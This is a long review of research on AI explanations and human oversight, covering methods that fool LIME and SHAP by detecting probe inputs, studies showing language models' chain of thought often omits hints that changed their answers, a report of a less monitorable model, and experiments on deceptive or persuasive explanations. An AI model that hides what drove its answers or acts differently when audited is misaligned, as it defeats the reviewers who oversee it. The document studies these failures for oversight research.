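Slack and colleagues described a more elaborate deception in 2020. LIME and some versions of SHAP feed the model artificial applications, many of which look odd, such as one for a 22-year-old with thirty years in the same job. A dishonest lender could therefore build software that recognises artificial applications and scores them by a harmless rule, while applying a discriminatory rule to real people. The explanation would show the harmless rule, because it is based mostly on the artificial applications.

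Later research on baselines and on what each method measures helps auditors ask better questions. An auditor who can run the lender's model on real applications has a fair chance of noticing either trick, but an applicant who has only a printed list of reasons does not.

### A language model's account of itself

A chatbot can explain its answer in ordinary prose, and many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a *chain of thought*. The model produces both in the same way as any other text, even though they look like reports of what led to the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such accounts are unlikely to come from genuine introspection.

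Researchers can't look up the true reason for a model's answer, so they give the model a reason to change its answer and check whether its explanation includes it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, record the answer, and then ask the question again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning includes the hint as a reason for choosing C.

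Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They added cues to their prompts to bias the models, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted, but the cues never appeared in their reasoning.

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models trained to reason at length. According to Young's summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports the paper's rate as under 20 per cent, probably because the rate varied so much between types of hint. Chen and colleagues also found that when training led models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

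Young's own study covers 12 models whose developers have published the weights. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and on average the reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 70 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a weak predictor of it.

These figures look much better than the earlier ones, but they depend heavily on which system does the counting. Young had two automated systems judge the same texts. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched for keywords and passed doubtful cases to three other language models.

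| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the keyword system |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained the answer key without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

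The gap is widest for the professor. A text that mentions the professor but presents the same answer as the result of independent argument would pass a keyword search, though a stricter judge could reasonably reject it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this study and 39 per cent in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser standard of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model, so the two figures don't show that models have become more likely to disclose what influenced their answers.

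People who use a chatbot often see only its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4 per cent of them the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in another 11.8 per cent it appeared in neither. Someone who read only the answers would therefore have seen no mention of the hint in about two thirds of the cases.

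Whether an explanation mentions an influence also depends on how that influence reached the model. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) tested 15 models with cues about what a user would prefer. All 15 more often followed a cue without mentioning it when the cue came from a tool, such as a document search, than when the user stated it. In 28 of 30 comparisons, cues that the model had to infer also went unmentioned more often than explicit ones. A bank's assistant that reads an applicant's file is in a similar position, because most of what influences its output will come from documents rather than from the loan officer's question.

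Real loan applications don't contain planted hints, so a harder test is whether a model's reasoning leaves out influences that come from the model itself. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for these in hiring and loan decisions by changing one characteristic of an application at a time and comparing acceptance rates. In the hiring task, five of seven models favoured female candidates without mentioning gender in their reasoning. The effects were small, at about 3 to 5 percentage points, but a reviewer who read the reasoning for one candidate could not have seen them. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models that had to choose an activity at random tended to pick ones they favoured, and their reasoning usually presented the choice as random.

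OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning Astra's written reasoning was less likely to reveal misbehaviour to someone checking it.

### Does the account help anyone predict the model?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that planted hints are a poor test for the newest models, which are swayed by them less and less often. They propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, if a model's explanation attributes a heart disease diagnosis to the patient's age, the diagnosis should be more likely to change for a younger patient.

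They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, drawn mostly from data on health, employment, income and marketing. Five other language models predicted the answer to the second case in each pair, once with the explanation of the first case and once without it. The measure is the share of the avoidable errors that the explanation removed:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

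If explanations raised the share of correct predictions from 70 to 79 per cent, they would cut the error rate from 30 to 21 per cent, a gain of 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also helped human participants predict a model's answers, although the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers constructed the second case.

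This is evidence in favour of such explanations, but a further test by Mayne and colleagues limits what it shows. They replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were better by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so explanations written without access to the model's workings produced roughly nine tenths of the gain. Most of the benefit seems to come from a sensible account of why anyone might give that answer.

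Some explanations made prediction worse. Between 5 and 15 per cent, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it made the car swerve into the men. If 6 per cent of the explanations on the ward misled the nurse this badly, she would see about two such explanations each morning among those for her thirty patients.

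It's unclear whether better models will explain their decisions more faithfully. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to name a change that would alter their decision, and larger models more often named one that did. Mayne and colleagues, however, found that size helped only up to a modest level. The counterfactual self-explanations study also found that one way of prompting made explanations look more like human reasons but made them less faithful. Inspecting a model's internal workings hasn't offered an easy solution so far either. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations by changing the input and observing what the model did, and found that inspection tools added nothing to what could be learned from the text.

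Even a completely faithful explanation may not show the nurse whether the model's answer is correct, because it can accurately describe bad reasoning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between how faithful a model's reasoning was and whether its answer was correct.

### Should readable models replace explained ones?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when much is at stake, organisations should use readable models from the start instead of adding explanations to unreadable ones. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which people those are.

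A LIME explanation of one refusal only has to match the model near that case. The applicant still needs to know how good the match was for her, and she can't tell from a list of reasons unless the bank includes an estimate.

Rudin also points out that an imitation can match a model's outputs while using different inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model that approximated the score, found that race mattered in their model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other inputs that are correlated with race. Such a score can still harm Black defendants, but to correct it, a court would have to know which inputs the score uses.

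A reviewer can also see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS does not use the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who could read the model would see the omission and could allow for it. The nurse would likewise see that the software has no input for stairs or for a daughter who is away until Saturday.

Rudin's boldest claim is that using a readable model usually doesn't reduce accuracy, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table. In her work on failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data, and readable results helped her team find errors in the data and improve the predictions. She also reports that a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information.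 If clerks mistype 1 per cent of the entries, most defendants' COMPAS forms will contain at least one error.

Later comparisons mostly support her on data in tables. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on such data, especially when there is little of it, and that combinations of many decision trees generally beat neural networks. But those combinations are hard to read. In the tests reported in *XNNTab* (2025), a new type of readable network outperformed older readable models on nearly all datasets and matched or came slightly below a leading method that combines trees. Using the older models had therefore meant losing some accuracy. The loss may be small, but in a hospital that discharges 50,000 patients a year, losing one percentage point of accuracy means 500 more wrong discharge dates.

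No single readable method is best for every task. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 of them on 216 tables of real data. A type of additive model and a method that searches for short formulas tended to do best at predicting quantities, but the ranking was not predictable for sorting cases into categories. A bank that wants a readable model for approvals and refusals will therefore have to try several.

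Additive models that include pairs of inputs can also be hard to interpret, although experts often call them transparent because they can plot each pair as a contour map. The maps can be so jagged that nobody can check them against what is known about the subject (Koike, 2026). In *BAM*, Koike addresses this by allowing only simple, smooth shapes. On six datasets, the simplified models were about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with jagged maps.

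Rudin's argument is harder to apply to images and text. A single dot in an X-ray means nothing by itself, unlike an applicant's debt, so a doctor can't be given a short list of rules about dots. Rudin accepts that neural networks brought large gains in accuracy on images and that readability is much harder to define there. She maintains that developers can still make the software partly readable, for instance by having it compare an image with known cases. She sharply criticizes the usual alternative, a *saliency map*, which highlights the parts of a picture that influenced the output. In her example, the map of evidence that a picture shows a husky looks almost the same as the map of evidence that it shows a flute.

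No readable substitute exists for a chatbot that answers any question in prose, so tests of the chatbot's own explanations are the best evidence available. But a bank doesn't need a chatbot to score a loan. Most of the decisions Rudin has in mind, including bail and credit, rest on facts that fit in a table. A hospital could use a readable model for discharge dates, based on age, route of admission and known illnesses, and still need a neural network to read the same patient's chest X-ray.

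## Do explanations help reviewers reject bad recommendations?

On average, explaining a recommendation makes the people who receive it only slightly more accurate. Haag pooled 33 studies in which people sorted cases into categories, such as loans to approve or refuse. People who got AI advice with an explanation did clearly better than people who got no advice, with a standardised difference (Hedges' *g*) of 0.52 (about 4,600 participants). Their advantage over people who got AI advice without an explanation was only 0.09 (about 7,700 participants).

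If results follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.52 means that the average person with explained advice is more accurate than about 70 per cent of people without advice. A difference of 0.09 means that the average person with explained advice is more accurate than about 54 per cent of people with unexplained advice, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. If nurses' accuracy typically varies by ten percentage points around their average, explained advice would give them about five more right decisions per hundred than no advice, but only about one more than the same advice without explanations, so most of the benefit would come from the advice itself.

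Even the estimate of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, the chance that flaws in its methods distorted its result. These flaws included unclear random assignment and the removal of participants after the experiment had begun. The estimated benefit of explanations was 0.28 in the studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those at low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 0.15, so the remaining studies are consistent with either no benefit or a small one.

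The type of explanation made no significant difference, with estimates of 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar past cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Haag suspects that an explanation helps when its form suits the task, so the same type could help with one task and hinder with another. The review covers only accuracy, and only explanations that people saw while deciding, not those they studied afterwards to do better next time.

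### Agreeing more with right and wrong advice

An average near zero can hide a change in which errors get through. Suppose the software on the ward judges whether each patient is fit to go home tomorrow, and is right about 80 patients in 100. Explanations might change the nurse's decisions like this:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers she accepts | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
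| Wrong answers she rejects | 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Right decisions in total | 82 | 82 |

The only change is that she agrees with the software more often. Her accuracy is the same, but she now accepts 14 wrong answers instead of 10. If most of those wrong answers send home patients who are still too sick to leave, the ward has become more dangerous.

When software is more accurate, it is easier to miss an increase in the share of wrong answers that reviewers accept if only their overall accuracy is measured. Software that is right 90 per cent of the time gives nine right answers for every wrong one. Accepting one percentage point more of the right answers therefore offsets accepting nine percentage points more of the wrong ones, leaving overall accuracy unchanged.

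Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found much the same pattern in real decisions. Many earlier studies had reported that explained advice made people more accurate. In all seven for which Bansal and colleagues could give figures, the AI alone had done better than people with its help. In one of them, people telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with explained advice, while the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. In a study like that, anything that makes people agree with the AI more will improve their accuracy, including an explanation that contains no information.

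Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The workers could not earn the top bonuses on the reviews just by copying the AI. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or, for the logic questions, a short argument written by an expert.

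On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI alone 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, and those who also saw the words that led to the AI's answer were right 88 per cent of the time. In all three tasks, people with the AI's help were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy.

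The totals concealed opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when that answer was right. When it was wrong, the explanation made them less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions. The book reviews were an exception, with 5 per cent better performance on the AI's errors. Most people could spot those particular errors without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious mistakes taught them to rely on the AI less. (The workers learned after each review whether they had been right, which most reviewers never do.)

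To address this, the researchers tried showing explanations for both the AI's first and second choices whenever its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final answers were no more accurate, presumably because they rejected some correct recommendations along with the wrong ones.

A 2021 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also weakened the assumption that people correct a model better when they can see how it works. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model, and some could see its few inputs and their weights. These participants were better at predicting the model's estimates. But they were no better at following the model when it was useful, and they were worse at noticing when it was badly wrong, apparently because the extra detail distracted them. In figures that Bansal and colleagues take from this research,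 the average error was $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with the model, and $200,000 for the model alone.

### Advice with a built-in bias

Explanations might be more useful against software with a consistent fault, since reviewers would keep seeing the same strange reason. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 experiment published in JAMA. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Some of the AI advice came from models the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw heat maps marking the parts of the chest X-ray that the advice was based on.

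Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time.

| AI advice | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| From a standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| From a deliberately biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased advice, and that recovery could be due to chance. In principle, they could have exposed the biased models by marking areas irrelevant to the disease. Most clinicians apparently could not use them to detect the bias, or did not try.

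Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, told people outright about an AI's bias, whereas a heat map leaves the reader to work out that something is wrong. They asked 48 Americans with no special training to grant or deny parole to people whose profiles came from real arrest records in Florida. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation plus a chart. The chart showed how biased the AI was, which ethnic group the bias hurt, and how much each input contributed to it.

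Participants agreed with the AI in 58.9 per cent of cases without the chart and 56.6 per cent with it, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.305). Accuracy was about 60 per cent with or without the chart. The chart could hardly have raised it, because the researchers had invented both the advice and the charts. They made the advice right exactly half the time and used a random number generator to set the amount of bias on each chart. The experiment can therefore test only whether a warning about bias makes people more wary of a recommendation, and the warning had little effect. The recruiters and bank staff in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues did not respond to a warning either.

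The paper's title is based on a different result. On average, participants' accuracy for Black and for white candidates differed by 26.6 percentage points when they decided alone, 16.7 with AI advice and 11.1 with the chart as well. But they made only eight decisions alone, then 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and small samples can produce large gaps by chance. Someone with no bias who is right 60 per cent of the time would have an expected gap between the two groups of about 27 points over eight decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. These figures are so close to the reported ones that the gap could have shrunk without anyone becoming fairer. Daish and colleagues say they found no significant effect of the unequal numbers in a simulation they ran beforehand, but this calculation suggests that the effect is large.

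Participants also found the system with the chart harder to use. Its average score on a standard usability questionnaire was 65 out of 100, compared with 73 for the AI advice alone.

### When checking costs less than doing the work

Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people ignore many explanations because reading them isn't worth the effort. Someone given a recommendation can accept it, work out the answer herself, or check the explanation. If checking takes almost as much effort as solving the problem, she gains little by it and will tend to accept the recommendation. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only when checking it takes much less effort than doing the task.

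In five experiments, 731 people had to find the right exit from a maze with the help of a fallible AI. The AI's explanation was a highlighted path. In easy mazes the path made no difference, because people could trace the route almost as quickly themselves. In hard mazes it led people to accept fewer of the AI's wrong answers, because seeing that a line crosses a wall is much quicker than solving the maze. People were also more careful when a right answer earned them more.

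The same reasoning applies to the nurse who has time to check only five of her thirty discharge dates before the morning round. If each date linked to the line in the chart that influenced it most, and reading that line took 30 seconds, she could check that line for all thirty patients in 15 minutes.

But even if the line is correct, the date could still be wrong. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* judges an explanation by whether the reader can use it to verify the answer. The path through the maze passes this test, because the reader can see whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. Highlighted words in a beer review show which words counted, but the reader still has to judge whether the review is positive. Nobody can verify a discharge date on the morning the nurse sees it, because it is a forecast. If she checked the chart of the man with pneumonia for heart failure,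 she could find a wrong entry, but she would not learn about the stairs. Fok and Weld conclude that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever kind of explanation the software provides.

The nurse could verify the software's explanation if the software answered a different question. For example, if it warned that a patient was allergic to penicillin and linked to the entry in his notes, she could read the entry in ten seconds and see whether the warning was justified.

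### Two kinds of puzzle, two results

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that written explanations from a language model did not measurably help participants with one kind of puzzle but helped them a great deal with another. The participants were science and engineering students who were paid for each right answer.

The first kind of puzzle shows a grid of shapes with one panel missing. In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation, which was either a short text or a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 37 to 50 per cent when they saw the answer, and was 49 per cent after they saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation, even though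 their accuracy had not improved.

A second experiment divided 100 other students into five groups of 20. The researchers chose ten grid puzzles, six of which the AI had solved. Students without AI got 25 per cent right, and every group with AI got between 54 and 61 per cent, whatever accompanied the AI's answer. On the puzzles the AI had got wrong, students with a written explanation found the right answer 16 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for those who instead saw the probability the AI assigned to each option. The differences between the four groups with AI fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055) and the groups were small, so the result is weak evidence that fluent text hides errors, though it justifies a larger experiment.

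The second kind of puzzle was the LSAT logic question. Eighty students each answered ten, and the AI was again right on six.

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Accepted its right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
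| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the language model's explanations helped students accept right answers and correct wrong ones. The students who read them were the only group to score higher than the AI, which scored 60 per cent. The benefit was far larger than the average in Haag's review.

The contrast may arise because explanations are easier to check for logic questions than for grid puzzles. A logic question and its explanation are both in words, so a reader can follow the argument and notice an invalid step. To check the explanation of a grid puzzle, she has to translate sentences back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues offer a similar account but point out that the experiments differed in other ways, including the AI model, the quality of the explanations and how well the AI's probabilities reflected its errors.

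The size of the effect needs confirmation, because each group had only 20 students. The paper also prints the same test result for error correction and overall accuracy, so one is probably a copying mistake. Other experiments with LSAT questions have been less encouraging. Bansal and colleagues found no benefit from the experts' arguments that Cohen and colleagues reused for their expert group. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which access to a language model's responses improved people's accuracy by 10 per cent. But when the model was equally likely to be right or wrong, people with its help were 4 per cent less accurate than the model alone.

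Even the best group in the table failed to correct more than half of the AI's wrong answers.

### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

A language model can write an explanation for any answer, including a wrong one. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) reports that when researchers asked models to explain incorrect answers, the explanations made those answers look right to both people and other language models acting as judges. The explanations often restated the question to suit the wrong answer or mentioned only the details in its favour. The people who rated them often disagreed with one another, so the study is better evidence that such explanations exist than of how strongly they persuade.

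Nobody told these models to deceive anyone, but asking them for explanations was enough to produce deceptive ones. Reviewers are ordinarily in the same situation when their software attaches a paragraph of reasons to each recommendation, because they will get a paragraph in favour of the wrong recommendations too.

In 2025, Danry and colleagues studied deliberate deception by asking participants to judge whether news headlines were true, with help from a language model that sometimes gave false verdicts. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. They also increased belief in false headlines, and reduced belief in true ones, more than false verdicts without explanations did. Neither a reflective thinking style nor distrust of AI reliably protected people. But explanations were less persuasive when the stated reason did not logically support the verdict. This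 suggests that readers can notice a gap in an argument but struggle when the argument is valid and its facts are invented. A nurse would have the same difficulty with an explanation that cited a blood test the patient never had, unless she checked the test results.

Software can gain people's trust without giving them a real reason. In 2019, Eiband and colleagues studied "placebic" explanations, which are phrased as reasons but contain no information. On the ward, an example would be "Thursday, based on an analysis of this patient's data." People reported trusting a system with these explanations about as much as one with real explanations. The idea goes back to a psychology experiment from the 1970s, in which people let a stranger jump the queue for a photocopier about as readily when she said she had to make copies as when she gave a proper reason.

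Satisfaction was no better a guide in the studies by Shymanski and colleagues and by Bansal and colleagues. Bansal and colleagues asked workers whether the AI's help had been useful. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent said yes when the screen showed expert explanations, with arguments for a second choice when the answer was in doubt, compared with 57 per cent when it showed only the AI's answer and its confidence, but workers were no more accurate with the explanations.

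### What goes on in the reader

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), examined why an explanation might both help and harm the same reader. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants could change their answers after seeing an AI's recommendation, and about half of them also saw a SHAP chart of how each feature of the car had influenced the recommendation. The researchers had tampered with the data so that the AI was wrong half the time, and they gave participants no feedback.

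Over the 12 cars, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong recommendation about once on average. They switched from a wrong answer to a right recommendation only 0.6 times, so the AI made them slightly less accurate. The charts made little difference. People who saw them switched to wrong answers a little more often, but the correlation was 0.105, which could be chance in a group of 200.

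Answers to the questionnaire afterwards may explain why the effect was so small. People who felt they understood how the AI reached its recommendations also considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome. Both beliefs were associated with switching to wrong answers more often. Overall, people who felt they understood the AI followed more of its wrong recommendations. But among people with similar beliefs about its competence and responsibility, those who felt they understood it better switched to wrong answers less often. Understanding may help people resist bad advice, but the trust and sense of shared responsibility that accompany it may cancel that benefit.

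This account is plausible but not established. The researchers assigned the charts at random, but they only measured trust and responsibility. Someone who had followed the AI all along might well have called it competent afterwards.

Readers may also differ in how they respond to the same explanation. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, combined data from two experiments in which 242 people judged loan or job applications. Some participants saw an explanation of the individual recommendation, such as a list of the applicant's features and how each one influenced the recommendation. Others saw a more general summary of the model's rules or behaviour. All participants also saw how confident the AI was and completed a questionnaire about how much they enjoy demanding mental work.

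When the AI was right, explanations of the individual case produced more accurate decisions than general summaries. Its stated confidence mattered more, and high confidence nearly tripled the odds that a person decided correctly. The surprise came when the AI was wrong and unsure of its answer:

| | Copied the wrong answer after a general summary | Copied it after an explanation of the case |
|---|---|---|
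| People who enjoy demanding mental work less | 28% | 11% |
| People who enjoy it more | 17% | 24% |

One would expect reasons to be most useful to people who like to think things through, but such people may be good at turning the reasons they receive into a plausible case for a recommendation, even when it is wrong. The result may also be due to chance, because it rests on only 133 decisions and is barely significant (p = 0.041). Everyone in the comparison saw some kind of explanation, so we can't tell from it whether either kind was better than none.

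If the pattern is real, an explanation shown with a recommended discharge date could help one nurse reject a wrong date and persuade another to accept it. A hospital that looked only at their combined accuracy might conclude that the explanations had no effect.

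## Which changes to the review procedure help people catch errors?

Reviewers may catch more errors if they get outcome feedback, meaning that they learn afterwards which answers were right. The main evidence for this comes from *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of their re-analysis of the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled. Only ten of those studies gave any participants outcome feedback. In the table, a positive figure means synergy.

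| | Without outcome feedback | With outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Results where people also saw explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent credible intervals, which show how uncertain each estimate is. People who saw explanations but got no feedback clearly did worse than the better of the two alone. For people who got both explanations and feedback, the estimate is positive, but its interval includes zero, so the true effect could be zero or slightly negative.

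None of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the table compares different studies, which also used different tasks, people and AI systems. The pattern kept the same direction when Berger and colleagues checked the other study features that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered. But only 24 of the 370 results combine explanations with feedback, and they come from ten studies at most. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations increase synergy only when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is. That is a good hypothesis for an experiment, but this comparison can't establish it.

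Telling reviewers about past errors could plausibly help them catch new ones. A nurse who found out each week which of the software's discharge dates had been wrong might notice that the software had given the same reason for many of them, such as the patient's route of admission, and look more closely the next time she saw that reason.

Feedback could also make a reviewer less careful. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which people learned after each pair of faces whether they had judged it correctly. When the AI's advice kept turning out to be right, they relied on it more. This is sensible on average, but it makes the AI's rare errors easier to miss.

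### When the right answer comes late or never

Laboratory participants can learn the right answer within seconds, but many of the most important decisions produce late or noisy feedback, or none.

Suppose a judge decides on bail for 100 defendants. She releases 70, and ten of them fail to come to court. She jails the other 30, of whom 20 would have come. She has made 30 mistakes, but she can find out only about the ten released defendants who failed to come, and only months later. If she learned from this feedback, she would jail more people, although two thirds of her mistakes were needless detentions.

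Similarly, a manager who hires staff never sees how the rejected applicants would have done, and training and colleagues also influence the work of the people she hired. A child-abuse hotline worker who screens out a report usually hears nothing more about it, which could mean that the child is safe or only that nobody called again. A social worker's visit gives an answer sooner, but only for the families she chose to investigate.

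An institution can use old cases to supply some of the missing feedback. A hospital could have its nurses practise on last year's patient records and tell them after each one whether the patient came back within a month. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which reports three months of research on interfaces for overseers, treats feedback on overseers' own performance as part of a well-designed job.

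### Making the reviewer think first

*Cognitive forcing* means interface rules that make a reviewer think before she accepts a recommendation. Doctors use related methods, such as checklists and a deliberate pause before settling on a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such rules with 199 online workers in the United States. For each photograph of a meal, the workers were asked to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions with explanations, but in a quarter of the meals it missed the right ingredient. Some workers saw its suggestion at once. Under the forcing rules, workers had to click to see it, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

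| | Found the right ingredient, all meals | Found it when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI with explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| AI with explanation and a forcing rule | 57% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected, but people with no AI did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. Forcing also did not significantly change overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong about one meal in four, the figures imply that workers under a forcing rule were right on about 67 per cent of the other meals, compared with about 72 per cent for those who saw the suggestion at once. Forcing may have led people to reject some good advice as well as catch more errors.

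Workers who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Workers rated the forcing designs as more complex, but on average liked and trusted them about as much as the others. A hospital that let its staff vote on the interface might therefore reject the one that helps them catch the most errors.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing mainly benefited people who enjoy demanding mental work, but this depends on how success is measured. When the AI was wrong, only those people got significantly better at finding both the right ingredient and the best replacement, but they and the other participants improved by about the same amount at finding the ingredient alone.

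A gentler form of forcing leaves out part of the explanation, so that the reader has to complete it. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested partial explanations in two studies. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. In both tasks, a reader can quickly check an explanation by adding up the lengths along a path or looking at a corrected word, so hiding part of it may only make checking harder.

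### Advice on request, or only after disagreement

Kokje and colleagues tried delaying the advice and showing it selectively. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from a real face-recognition model that judged 92.5 per cent of the pairs correctly.

In one experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer automatically for half of the pairs and had to ask for it for the other half. They asked for it only 27 per cent of the time, apparently when they were unsure, and then tended to follow it whether it was right or wrong. Having to ask made them slightly less accurate on pairs the AI had judged correctly. It seemed to make them more accurate on pairs the AI had got wrong, but this difference was not statistically significant. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed advice can reduce overreliance, but can also lead people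 to reject good advice or never see it.

Another of their experiments complicates this conclusion. Its 86 participants judged each pair themselves, and in one condition they saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. Their final decisions were then right on 93.2 per cent of pairs, not significantly better than when they saw the advice from the start. But those decisions also matched about 38 of every 100 wrong answers from the AI, compared with about 28 when people saw the advice immediately.

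In about 26 of those 38 cases, the person had made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its answer, so no disagreement prompted a second look. In the other 12, the person had been right and then changed her mind. The AI was wrong about only three of the 40 pairs in each block of the experiment, so these proportions rest on few photographs. But the weakness comes from the rule itself. If the nurse and the software both overlook the stairs, a screen that prompts a second look only when they disagree will not prompt one.

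### Forty-eight listeners and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) reports a trial of whether thinking first helps when an AI malfunctions. In the trial, 48 people classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were junior doctors working under supervision and 11 were experienced doctors.

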